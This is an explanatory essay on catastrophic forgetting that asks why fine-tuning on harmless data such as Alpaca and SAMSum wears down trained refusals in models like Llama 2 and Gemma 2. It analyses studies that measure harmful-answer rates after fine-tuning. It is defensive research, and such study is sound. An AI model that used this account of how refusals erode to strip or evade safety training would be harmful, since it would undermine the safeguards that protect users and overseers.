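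The simplest reading is that the network had become reasonably good at addition, and that learning more sums did little to disrupt this ability. By the last stage, it had practised four sets of sums that all follow one rule, and five of the six sets in each epoch were familiar or nearly so. It had also gone through the ones sums 60 times instead of 40, although French's results suggest that extra practice alone gives little protection. Hetherington and Seidenberg credited the reminders, but those had stopped by then.

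On that reading, a network that answers 1+3 correctly may be working out the answer from what it has learned about sums in general, rather than recalling that particular sum. In the extreme case, a network learns to reproduce so many patterns that it reproduces any input. It can then no longer distinguish the patterns it has seen from those it hasn't, even though it has forgotten none of them. Noel and Amanda Sharkey called this catastrophic remembering in 1995. Pretraining of this kind protects whatever follows from the general rule, but it protects exceptions less.

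Results from the network that read words aloud hint at this. It already knew thousands of English words, a lot of relevant knowledge for a network of its time, but twenty trials in a row on PINT still made it worse at TINT. Training on a single word that many times in a row is extreme, though, and the damage was easy to repair.

### Larger networks and more pretraining

Hetherington and Seidenberg warned that nobody could find general principles by studying toy problems, including their own. Studies of much larger networks have since had mixed results.

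Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) reported the most encouraging result in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They trained transformers and ResNets (image-recognition networks) on tasks in sequence. Large pretrained networks forgot significantly less than networks that started from random weights, and resistance to forgetting improved steadily with both network size and the amount of pretraining data. In the pretrained networks, the representations of different classes also became more orthogonal with scale. Hetherington had reported the same in far smaller networks, but the fact that forgetting and orthogonality both change with scale doesn't show that one causes the other.

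Sanket Vaibhav Mehta and colleagues also found that pretrained models forget less, but they connected this to the shape of the loss. Pretraining seemed to lead to flatter regions, where moving the weights raises the loss only slowly. For material that a network has already learned perfectly, the gradient is zero and the damage depends on curvature:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta$$

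Here $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and $H_{\text{old}}$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. In the first section's worked example, the weights moved from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.4, -0.8)$. The old loss curves only along the first weight, with a curvature of 1, so the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$, the same loss as in that section. If the curvature were half as large, the same movement would give a loss of 0.09.

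Flatness is therefore a second possible explanation for the protection, but it is not wholly separate from overlap. The loss on the old items curves along the directions those items use, and in the example only movement along the old item's hidden pattern did damage. A pretrained network could forget less because its updates avoid those directions or because the loss rises less steeply along them.

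Yun Luo and colleagues, however, reported that when they fine-tuned language models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of tasks, the larger models lost more of their general knowledge and reasoning ability. They suggested that the larger models had more to lose because they started with higher scores. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that starts at 60% can fall 35 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 35% can fall only 10.

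These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well pretrained networks retained tasks they then learned in sequence, while Luo's group measured abilities the models had before the sequence began. The tasks, networks and starting scores also differed, so the two results don't establish opposite rules about how model size affects forgetting. Both studies also used models that are now old.

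More pretraining doesn't always protect a network either. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, pretrained on different amounts of text. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer's group attributed this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. The flatness explanation would predict roughly the reverse if more pretraining always led to flatter regions.

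All of these results are task accuracies or general benchmark scores, so they are not direct evidence of how refusals change with a model's size or the length of its pretraining.

### Refusals arrive late, but that can't be the whole answer

Pretraining can protect what a network learns afterwards. It protected the new lists in McRae and Hetherington's work and the tasks in the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues, all of which were learned after pretraining. Developers also add refusals after pretraining, with far less data, but this timing alone does not make refusals fragile.

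In the most relevant experiment, by Qi and colleagues, two extensively pretrained models answered many more harmful requests after training on Alpaca, while keeping their general abilities. So pretraining does not fully protect refusals. We do not know whether it protects them a little, because the natural control is a model with the same refusals and no pretraining, and a model that has never learned language can hardly learn to refuse requests.

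Comparing the two models also cannot show whether size has an effect, because they came from different companies, had different safety training and started from different harmfulness rates.

A more promising explanation, though still a conjecture, is that refusals are exceptions to a rule. In most of what a chat model learns, an answer follows a question. A harmful question has the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary as a harmless one, but calls for a different response. Refusals are therefore like TINT after a block of trials on PINT, or French's 50 members of Congress after the mavericks, in that similar inputs require conflicting outputs. Training on Alpaca gives the model thousands of examples of answering and none of refusing. Pretraining helps a model keep its grammar and arithmetic, but it could do little to protect its refusals, or even make them easier to lose by strengthening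 the habit of answering.

Alternatively, refusals may be weakly learned because there is so little safety training, in which case any later training might erode them, whether or not the new examples teach compliance. Fine-tuning on text that is as unfamiliar to the model as Alpaca but contains no questions and answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If refusals are exceptions to a habit of answering, this text should damage them less than Alpaca does for the same amount of change in the weights.

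Testing the effect of size would require a family of models that share their pretraining data and safety training and differ only in number of weights. Each would need the same benign fine-tuning, with tests of refusal and general knowledge before and after. The models would also need similar refusal rates at the start. Otherwise the comparison would have the problem that Luo's group raised, where a model seems to forget more because it started with more that it could lose.

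## Similar tasks interfere more: people and networks on the same task

If refusals are exceptions to a habit of answering, fine-tuning should do the most damage when its examples resemble harmful requests but call for a different response. French's claim about overlap leads to the same prediction. But a new item that resembles old ones tends to start with a smaller error, which limits the damage. It isn't obvious which effect should be larger.

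In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to people and to small networks. Participants learned where six imaginary plants grow on a planet by turning a dial to a position on a ring. Each plant had a summer and a winter position, and the rule was the angle between them, which was the same for all six plants, say 120° clockwise. Participants placed a plant for summer, saw the correct position, and then did the same for winter. They had to memorize the summer positions, but anyone who had worked out the rule could infer the winter ones.

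After ten rounds of these plants (task A), six new plants appeared without any announcement (task B). The rule stayed the same for 103 participants, shifted by 30° for 101 (the near group) and shifted by 180° for another 101 (the far group). Then the first six plants came back, but participants now got feedback only on summer, so nothing corrected them if they used the wrong rule for winter.

The accuracy of an answer is 1 minus its error divided by 180°, so random answers average 0.5. Transfer is the winter accuracy in the first round of task B minus that in the last round of task A. It is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means that the old rule helped more. Interference is the probability that a participant uses rule B when the first plants return. To estimate it, Holton and colleagues took the angle $\phi$ between each winter answer and the correct summer position, and fitted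 a mixture of two distributions to these angles:

$$p(\phi) = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{VM}(\phi;\, r_A, \kappa) + \pi\,\mathrm{VM}(\phi;\, r_B, \kappa)$$

VM is the von Mises distribution, a bell curve for angles. The two curves are centred on the rules $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $\kappa$ describes how tightly the answers cluster around them. The weight $\pi$ is the interference, from 0 (always rule A) to 1 (always rule B).

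Similar rules made the new plants easier. Transfer was better in the same-rule group ($d = 1.33$) and the near group ($d = 0.93$) than in the far group. The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. But the near group then applied rule B to the old plants more often than the far group did ($d = 0.53$; 95% confidence interval for the difference in probability, 0.08 to 0.31). Holton and colleagues had registered this prediction in advance, and it held in both the original sample ($d = 0.55$) and a replication ($d = 0.50$). In the same-rule group, whose rule never changed, answers at the retest stayed close to the correct positions.

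The comparison leaves out 28 people who kept using rule A throughout task B, because they had learned no new rule that could interfere. Judging from the group sizes, 21 of them were in the near group and seven in the far group. They would probably have used rule A at the retest too, so including them would narrow the gap.

Interference also measures which rule people use, not how wrong their answers are. Someone in the near group who switches completely to rule B is off by 30°, which lowers their accuracy by a sixth of the scale. Someone in the far group would lose as much accuracy on average by using rule B for only one answer in six.

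### How the networks kept or lost the old rule

Holton and colleagues trained one network per participant on that participant's sequence of trials, repeated 100 times in each phase. Each network had 12 input units (one per plant), 50 hidden units and four output units, for the cosine and sine of the summer and winter positions. The networks were linear, so each hidden unit passed on a weighted sum of its inputs. The output is therefore $f = W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ holds the input weights and $W_2$ the output weights. All the weights started close to zero, and training on task B began with the weights from the end of task A.

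The networks' results were more extreme than people's. Networks in the near condition lost the old rule completely and applied rule B to the first six plants, while those in the far condition showed no interference.

A little algebra helps to explain the difference. Because every plant has its own input unit, training on new plants never changes the input weights of the old ones. The hidden pattern of an old plant stays fixed, and its output can change only through the shared output weights:

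$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = \Delta W_2\, h_{\text{old}}$$

As in the single-output case from the first section, this happens only if the new plants' hidden patterns overlap with the old pattern. The new patterns start near zero, so the overlap depends on the directions in which they grow during training.

After task A, the output weights respond almost entirely to one plane in the hidden space, since two dimensions are enough to represent a ring. Backpropagation sends errors back through these same weights, so a new plant's pattern at first grows inside that plane. How far it grows depends on whether the plane can already produce roughly the right outputs. For a plant with a given summer position, the cosine between its target outputs under two rules that differ by an angle $\delta$ is

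$$\frac{1 + \cos\delta}{2}$$

This value is 1 for the same rule, 0.93 for a shift of 30° and 0 for a shift of 180°. In the near condition, the old plane is almost good enough. The new patterns quickly grow within it, and training corrects the remaining 30° by adjusting the output weights. Those weights then produce the new angle for every plant in the plane, including the old ones, so the loss is complete.

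In the far condition, errors on summer trials push a new pattern one way within the plane, and errors on winter trials push it back by about the same amount, so the network has to develop a second plane from its tiny initial weights, which is slow. The far networks made little progress at the start of task B, much as they had at the start of task A.

Holton and colleagues checked for separate planes by measuring principal angles. They used principal component analysis to find the plane that best captured the hidden patterns of the six old plants, and did the same for the new plants. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other:

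$$\theta_1 = \arccos\big(\sigma_{\max}(V_A^{\top} V_B)\big)$$

The columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two planes, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, which here is the largest cosine between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The angle was 0° in the same and near conditions and 90° in the far condition. An angle of 0° guarantees only that the planes share one direction, like two walls that meet at a corner. But in the same and near conditions, the hidden activity occupied no more dimensions after task B than before it, so the tasks shared the whole plane. In the far condition, the number of dimensions doubled.

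### Lumpers and splitters

The near group's average combines two patterns: at the retest, most people in the group used mainly rule A or mainly rule B. Holton and colleagues called the 42 whose answers fitted rule A better "splitters" and the 38 whose answers fitted rule B better "lumpers", terms Charles Darwin used for two kinds of taxonomist.

Changing the size of the networks' initial input weights could make them behave like either group. When these weights are tiny, the hidden patterns grow from almost nothing and take on the structure of the task. Researchers call this rich learning, and all the networks described so far learned this way. When the weights are large, each plant starts with a strong random pattern that, in a layer of 50 units, is usually close to orthogonal to the others. The network can then learn the task mostly by changing its output weights while the hidden patterns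 barely change, which is called lazy learning.

The table compares people in the near group with networks trained on the same schedules. One of the six plants in task A never had winter feedback, so a correct winter answer for it required generalizing the rule.

| Measure | Splitters | Lazy networks | Lumpers | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | low by definition | 0.20 | high by definition | 1.00 |
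| Transfer | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Angle between the two tasks' planes | – | 75° | – | 0.5° |

Lumpers transferred and generalized better than splitters, so they weren't simply paying less attention. But they were worse at memorizing individual positions and at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (76% correct, against 90% for splitters). The match with the networks is suggestive, but Holton and colleagues didn't record brain activity, and the size of a network's initial weights has no direct counterpart in the brain.

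French and Lewandowsky disagreed over whether reducing overlap harms generalization. In this task, lower overlap went with worse generalization. The lazy networks mostly kept the old rule, but they did only slightly better than chance on the plant without winter feedback.

Similar tasks can also interfere when people learn them together. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) taught volunteers to predict whether seeds would grow. Growth depended on sun and water for one kind of seed, and on the seed's position on a map for the other. The two tasks had the same underlying structure for 27 people and different structures for another 27. The same-structure group scored 60% during training, and the other group scored 67% ($d = 0.80$). In the same-structure group, brain activity for the two tasks was correlated at first but became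 more distinct with practice, while the gap in scores shrank. This doesn't contradict the good results of Holton's same-rule group, because Menghi and colleagues alternated the tasks and measured how well people learned them, not how well they retained an earlier one.

### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

The single-output case shows how forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity. Suppose an old item and a new one should both produce an output of 1. Their hidden patterns have length one and a cosine of $c$, and the weights equal the old item's pattern. The network already outputs $c$ for the new item, so its error is $1 - c$. Removing that error moves the old output by $c(1-c)$, which leaves a squared error on the old item of

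$$c^2(1-c)^2$$

The old item is undamaged when the two items are identical ($c = 1$), because there is nothing to correct, and when their patterns are orthogonal ($c = 0$), because the correction doesn't affect it. The damage is greatest at $c = 0.5$, where the squared error is 0.0625. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived the same curve for worst-case forgetting in linear models with far more weights than their data require.

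*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found such a peak in image-recognition networks, after two results that seemed to conflict over whether similarity reduces forgetting. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two more kinds of object than when it learned two kinds of animal. But when a network had first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, further training on objects hurt the old object categories more than the animal ones.

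They proposed that similarity depends on how the network represents the images, not on how people would classify them. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so both new tasks are fairly similar to the old one, and the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. A network trained on both objects and animals has learned to separate them, so training on new objects has little effect on its animal categories. To test this, they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the initial training, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced forgetting. They then blended the old task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

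Another of their experiments is closer to the case of refusals. A network learned three categories of animals and three of objects. Training then continued with new species in two of the animal categories, for example raccoons in place of foxes. Among the four categories whose images did not change, performance fell most on the remaining animal category, large carnivores.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced the peak with tasks whose similarity they could set exactly. A "student" network learned to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks in turn, and the cosine between the teachers' input weights measured how similar the tasks were. Forgetting was low when the teachers were identical or orthogonal, and highest in between. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced this pattern to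 how the student used its two hidden units. With orthogonal teachers, the student learned the second task mainly with its spare unit. With identical teachers, it reused the unit it had already trained, which needed no lasting change. With moderately similar teachers, it did some of both, and the changes to the trained unit worsened its performance on the first task.

The 2021 work also separated similarity in the features that tasks use from similarity in their outputs. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into low and high can use the same features with different outputs, whereas counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same outputs. When Lee, Goldt and Saxe held one kind of similarity fixed and varied the other, forgetting usually still peaked at an intermediate level. However, their student network had separate output weights for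 each task, so learning the second task could not overwrite the output weights for the first. A language model lacks this protection because it uses the same output weights for every task.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed a linear network with a single set of output weights. If $\rho_a$ is the similarity of the input features and $\rho_b$ the similarity of the outputs, the average error on the first task after learning the second is

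$$\text{error on old task} = \rho_a^2\,(1 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + \rho_a^2)$$

The term in brackets is the network's error on the new task before training on it. Forgetting therefore equals the squared input similarity multiplied by how much of the new task the network still has to learn. The table gives example values, scaled so that an untrained network has an error of 1.

| Input similarity | Unrelated outputs (0) | Partly similar outputs (0.5) | Same outputs (1) |
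|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hump is clear in the last column, where the outputs agree. When the outputs are unrelated, the error rises with input similarity, and at the highest similarity the network is worse at the old task than if it had never learned it. Hiratani found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. Scrambling the input pixels between tasks did little harm, but changing the required outputs pushed performance on the old task below chance.

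Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity, even when the outputs agree. Goldfarb and colleagues found that in a model with barely enough weights to fit its data, forgetting falls steadily as tasks become more similar. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which forgetting grew with the number of classes that two tasks did not share. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) found that, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity in one regime but declined steadily with similarity in another.

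### What this predicts for refusals

Benign fine-tuning is probably a case of similar inputs (harmful and harmless questions) with different outputs (refusals and answers). If the small networks are a good guide, the harmless datasets that damage refusals most should be those whose examples the model represents most like harmful requests. Researchers have tested this prediction on Llama 2. Data that the model represents very differently, perhaps chess notation, should do less damage. More examples of refusing harmful requests should do none, because their outputs are also similar. Within ordinary benign data, which contain few refusals, the damage should increase with similarity.

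The image experiments also show that interference depends on how similar the tasks are in the model's own representations. A model that represents harmful and harmless requests very differently should therefore lose fewer refusals when fine-tuned on the same data than one that doesn't.

Holton's networks are still weak evidence about a transformer. Their huge effect sizes (85 for transfer in the same condition compared with the far one) mostly reflect how little the simulated networks varied. The networks learned only six plants per task, and the rules differed only in one angle. The new plants also shared no input units with the old ones, so learning them left the old hidden patterns unchanged. But harmful and harmless requests share most of their words, so fine-tuning on harmless ones can also change how a model represents harmful ones. Holton and colleagues did find the main effects in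 networks with a simple nonlinearity, which makes the evidence slightly stronger.

Different starting weights also weaken the comparison with fine-tuning. The networks that lost the old rule completely started with very small weights, whereas fine-tuning starts with large, already useful weights and usually changes them only slightly. That is arguably closer to lazy learning, and the lazy networks in the near condition used the wrong rule only about 20% of the time.

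The result for far tasks may also depend on the type of network. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran the plant task on the same 305 schedules with small recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another. When the initial weights were small, an ordinary recurrent network lost the most accuracy on the old plants in the far condition, where Holton's networks had shown no interference. Some of that difference could come from the scoring, since using the wrong rule lowers accuracy six times as much in the far condition as in the near one. But they also found more interference in the far condition when they used the same kind of measure as Holton. A network with separate modules for the two tasks avoided most of the loss.

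Language models provide some more direct evidence, though for ordinary tasks rather than refusals. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) looked at test questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the new training data. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 137 general-knowledge questions in the third with the strongest conflict and four in the third with the weakest. This fits the idea that forgetting requires both overlap and conflicting updates to the shared weights.

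*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on four models, up to the size of Llama-2-7B. When the components important to both tasks in a pair were frozen and only the rest were fine-tuned on one task, performance on the other improved in every case, by 2% to 84% over ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing any part of a model also limits how much it can change, so this result supports the overlap explanation only if freezing the same number of unshared components helps less.

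## Does similar data wear down refusals more? A test in Llama 2

Luxi He and colleagues reported in 2024 that some harmless-looking subsets of ordinary data weaken refusals more than others. To test whether similarity explains the difference, researchers need to compare the new data with the data used to train the refusals, but developers rarely publish their safety data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore did their own refusal training in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

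Hsiung and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not yet trained to chat or refuse. They trained it to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and mixed in 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The safe responses to those prompts came from Llama-2-7b-Chat, so the model's refusals imitate Meta's. The researchers could then change which safety examples the model had learned from while keeping the later fine-tuning the same, so differences in the results can't come from one fine-tuning dataset being longer or harder than another. Holton's plant experiment did the reverse, keeping the first task fixed and varying the second.

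### Choosing the safety examples

To rank the safety examples, they used a version of the model that followed instructions but had no safety training. They fed it each example, prompt and answer together, and recorded the final hidden state at the last token of the answer. A safety example's similarity to a fine-tuning dataset was its average cosine with all $N$ examples in that dataset:

$$s(z') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(z_i),\, f(z')\big)$$

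Here $z'$ is the safety example, $z_i$ is a fine-tuning example and $f$ gives the hidden state. The highest-scoring safety examples formed the high-similarity subset and the lowest-scoring ones formed the low-similarity subset. A third subset was picked at random. Each subset came in two sizes, 1,000 and 5,000 examples.

The larger subsets overlap substantially. Two sets of 5,000 examples taken from opposite ends of a list of 7,774 must share 2,226, or nearly half of each set.

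After the safety training, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three epochs on one of two harmless datasets, Alpaca or SAMSum. SAMSum has about 16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries. They then gave the models harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues introduced, and a moderation model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Their harmfulness score is the share of answers labelled unsafe. This is an attack success rate, and it isn't comparable with Qi's harmfulness rate.

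### Results for the 7-billion-weight model

| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33% | 55.33% | 55.67% |
| 1,000, high similarity | 21.67% | 48.33% | 55.00% |
| 1,000, random | 21.67% | 56.33% | 48.67% |
| 1,000, low similarity | 21.33% | 45.33% | 47.67% |
| 5,000, high similarity | 7.00% | 44.67% | 39.00% |
| 5,000, random | 6.67% | 41.33% | 36.67% |
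| 5,000, low similarity | 6.67% | 39.67% | 35.67% |
| All 7,774 | 3.33% | 32.33% | 29.67% |

With 5,000 examples, the scores fall in the predicted order for both datasets. The three models had almost the same scores before this fine-tuning, so their starting points do not explain the order. The low-similarity model also learned the new task about as well as the high-similarity one, so it did not keep more refusals by learning less. After SAMSum, the two scored 50.09% and 50.31%, respectively, on a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries.

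But the effect of similarity was small compared with the total rise in harmfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmfulness by 37.67 points in the high-similarity model and by 33 in the low-similarity one, so choosing the least similar safety data avoided about an eighth of the damage. Before fine-tuning, 5,000 safety examples had made the model about 56 points less harmful than one with no safety data, but afterward the advantage was only 11 to 16 points.

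With 1,000 examples, the order does not hold on Alpaca. The random subset produced the most harmful model, which was slightly more harmful than the one trained without any safety data.

The abstract puts the benefit of low similarity at up to 10.33 points. No benign run in the table above has a gap that large, but two other runs match the figure, and it could come from either. In one, the 5,000-example 7B models were trained on Alpaca with a small amount of added safety data and scored 27.67% (high similarity) and 17.33% (low). In the other, the 13B Llama 2 models scored 80.33% (high) and 70.00% (low) after plain fine-tuning on SAMSum. The largest gap among the benign runs is 20 points, in the smallest model tested.

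### Could the gaps be noise?

The tables give one score per condition, with no error bars and no sign of repeated training runs. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 test prompts. With 300 prompts, the five-point gap on Alpaca is a difference of 15 answers. If the answers were independent draws, the standard error of that gap would be about four points, though using the same prompts for both models probably reduces it somewhat. The 10.33-point gap with added safety data is stronger evidence, at about three standard errors, but it is also one of the largest of many comparisons.

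That calculation covers only the choice of prompts. Training also involves randomness, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* by fine-tuning the same models on the same data five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights answered 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers, but nine points is still larger than most of the gaps that Hsiung and colleagues attribute to similarity.

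The case for a real effect rests instead on its consistency across models. They repeated the experiment with the larger Llama 2 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. This table shows how many points more harmful the high-similarity model was than the low-similarity one.

| Model | Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
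| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

All 16 gaps after fine-tuning are in the same direction. The comparisons share test prompts and much of their training data, so they are not independent, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce this result.

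Outside the 7B Llama, the high-similarity models were usually already more harmful before fine-tuning, by nearly six points on average. Fine-tuning widened the gap in six of the twelve comparisons and narrowed it in the other six, and the average rose only to about seven points. The starting scores are rough, because each one averages over models built for four different fine-tuning datasets. So in three of the four models, much of the low-similarity versions' apparent durability may reflect better refusal before fine-tuning. The 7B Llama, where the two subsets started level, gives the cleanest evidence that similarity affects forgetting itself, but its gaps are among those that a different seed could most easily reverse.

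If harmfulness rises steadily with similarity, the random subsets should fall in the middle. On SAMSum they did, in all four models and at both sizes. On Alpaca they did worst in five of eight comparisons. A random subset contains examples from both ends of the similarity ranking, so the Alpaca result doesn't necessarily show the pattern from the small networks, where forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity.

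Comparing the two fine-tuning datasets provides a further check. Hsiung and colleagues chose them to represent benign tasks of high and low similarity to the safety data. Alpaca is presumably the high-similarity dataset, since its questions look more like the prompts in a safety dataset than SAMSum's chat transcripts do. In the 7B Llama, SAMSum did less damage with 5,000 safety examples, as expected. In the 13B Llama, it did far more, leaving harmfulness at 70% to 80%, compared with about 50% for Alpaca, even though SAMSum has less than a third as many examples.

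Alpaca may also teach the model something that makes its answers look safer. When a 13B Llama with no safety data was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness score fell from 71.00% to 49.67%. The models with 5,000 safety examples scored between 48.67% and 53.33% after Alpaca, so their safety training no longer made a visible difference. A score after Alpaca therefore reflects both what the model forgot and what it learned from Alpaca.

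### More safety data did better than less similar data

The full set of 7,774 examples protected the 7B Llama better than any subset. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model scored 32.33% with the full set and 39.67% with only the 5,000 least similar examples. The full set is those 5,000 plus the 2,774 most similar, so adding the examples that supposedly make refusals fragile reduced the damage by more than seven points.

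The same happened in seven of the eight comparisons across the four models. The exception was the larger Gemma on Alpaca, where the full set was less than a point worse. In the 13B Llama, the extra examples lowered harmfulness by 11 points after Alpaca and by 17 after SAMSum.

This limits the practical advice but doesn't refute the similarity hypothesis, which concerns subsets of equal size. A developer with a fixed budget for safety training might gain a little by choosing examples unlike the expected fine-tuning data. Throwing away existing examples that resemble that data would probably be a mistake.

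### What the cosine measures

The similarity score is some distance from French's overlap between two hidden patterns. Averaging a safety example's cosines with every fine-tuning example gives the same number as a single inner product with their mean:

$$s(z') = \hat f(z') \cdot \bar f$$

$\hat f(z')$ is the safety example's hidden state, scaled to length one, and $\bar f$ is the average of the scaled states of the fine-tuning examples, so the ranking uses only one direction, towards the centre of the fine-tuning data. Alpaca's 52,000 examples include recipes, grammar exercises and history questions. A safety example could be almost identical to a few hundred of them and still rank low because it is far from the centre of the whole set. By French's account, those few hundred examples would be the ones likely to wear down refusals.

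The hidden state also comes from a model that never learned to refuse, and it is taken at the end of the answer, where there is usually no more text to predict. It can carry information about the topic, but it may also reflect length, layout or the way the text ends, so the measured similarity could partly be similarity of format. Matching the subsets on length and layout before comparing them would help to rule this out.

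Measuring the prompt and answer together is also a problem because forgetting in Hiratani's linear network depended separately on the similarity of the inputs and of the outputs. A single cosine for the whole exchange can be high because the questions are alike, which should make forgetting worse, or because the answers are alike, which should make it milder. If both are alike, the two effects would partly cancel, and the modest gaps might understate how much similar questions matter.

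*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* measured overlap more directly, though only for ordinary abilities. It identified the components that matter for each of two tasks and found that the more components the tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one task degraded the other. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used gradients instead, and found that benign data subsets with low gradient conflict damaged refusals about as much as random subsets did. This is evidence against gradient conflict as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against Hsiung's hypothesis, since two examples can have similar hidden states without having conflicting gradients.

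*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a useful design for a better test, although it studies lost facts rather than lost refusals. It compares three explanations. If fine-tuning just trains a habit of answering, new facts should do similar damage whatever form they take. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of facts. If overlapping representations are responsible, the model should mostly forget facts about entities similar to the new ones. The experiments used synthetic data in which overlap and the number of facts could be varied separately, and the results supported the overlap explanation.

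The equivalent question for refusals is which ones disappear first. Hsiung and colleagues report a single harmfulness score for each model, and a general tendency to answer requests could raise that score just as easily as overlap could. If overlap is responsible, the model should stop refusing harmful requests sooner when it represents them much like the new data.

### Similar, or just narrow?

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are fragile, and their selection method ties narrowness to similarity. Suppose two safety examples each have a cosine of $c$ with the centre of the fine-tuning data. The angle between them can be at most twice the angle that each makes with the centre, so (for positive $c$) their cosine with each other is at least

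$$2c^2 - 1$$

If $c$ is 0.9, the two examples must have a cosine of at least 0.62. If $c$ is 0.3, the minimum is −0.82, which is hardly a restriction. Examples close to the centre must be fairly close to one another, while examples far from it can point in many directions. A high-similarity subset is therefore likely to be narrower and could cover fewer kinds of harmful request. That would also explain why the high-similarity models often refused less even before fine-tuning.

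There is some independent support for the idea that narrow safety training is easy to undo. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an equation for how the probability of an aligned answer changes during supervised fine-tuning. One part of it, which they call the rebound force, depends on how concentrated the model's own answers are. In the simplest version of the theory, where a training step affects each possible next token separately, it is

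$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -S \sum_i p_i^2 + (1-S) \sum_i q_i^2$$

$S$ is the probability that the answer will be aligned, which for a harmful prompt means a refusal. The $p_i$ are the probabilities of each next token among answers that become refusals, and the $q_i$ are the same for the rest. In a well-trained model $S$ is near 1, so the first term dominates and pushes the refusal rate down. If every refusal begins with the same token, the sum of the squared $p_i$ is 1. If ten openings are equally likely, it is 0.1, and the push is a tenth as strong. Whether refusals decline also depends on a second force, which comes from the new training data. In the paper's experiments, varying the diversity of the safety data gave results consistent with the prediction.

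Trained refusals tend to be uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that models' responses to harmful instructions resemble one another significantly more than their responses to normal ones do. Models also learned a fixed refusal about as fast as a fixed but irrelevant sentence, in roughly 100 training steps, which suggests that they were learning a stock response that depended little on the prompt. The paper raises the possibility that such responses are as easy to overwrite as to learn. Hsiung's refusals may be of this kind, since they all come from one chat model and the published samples share much of their wording. This could help explain why every subset lost so much, regardless of its similarity to the new data.

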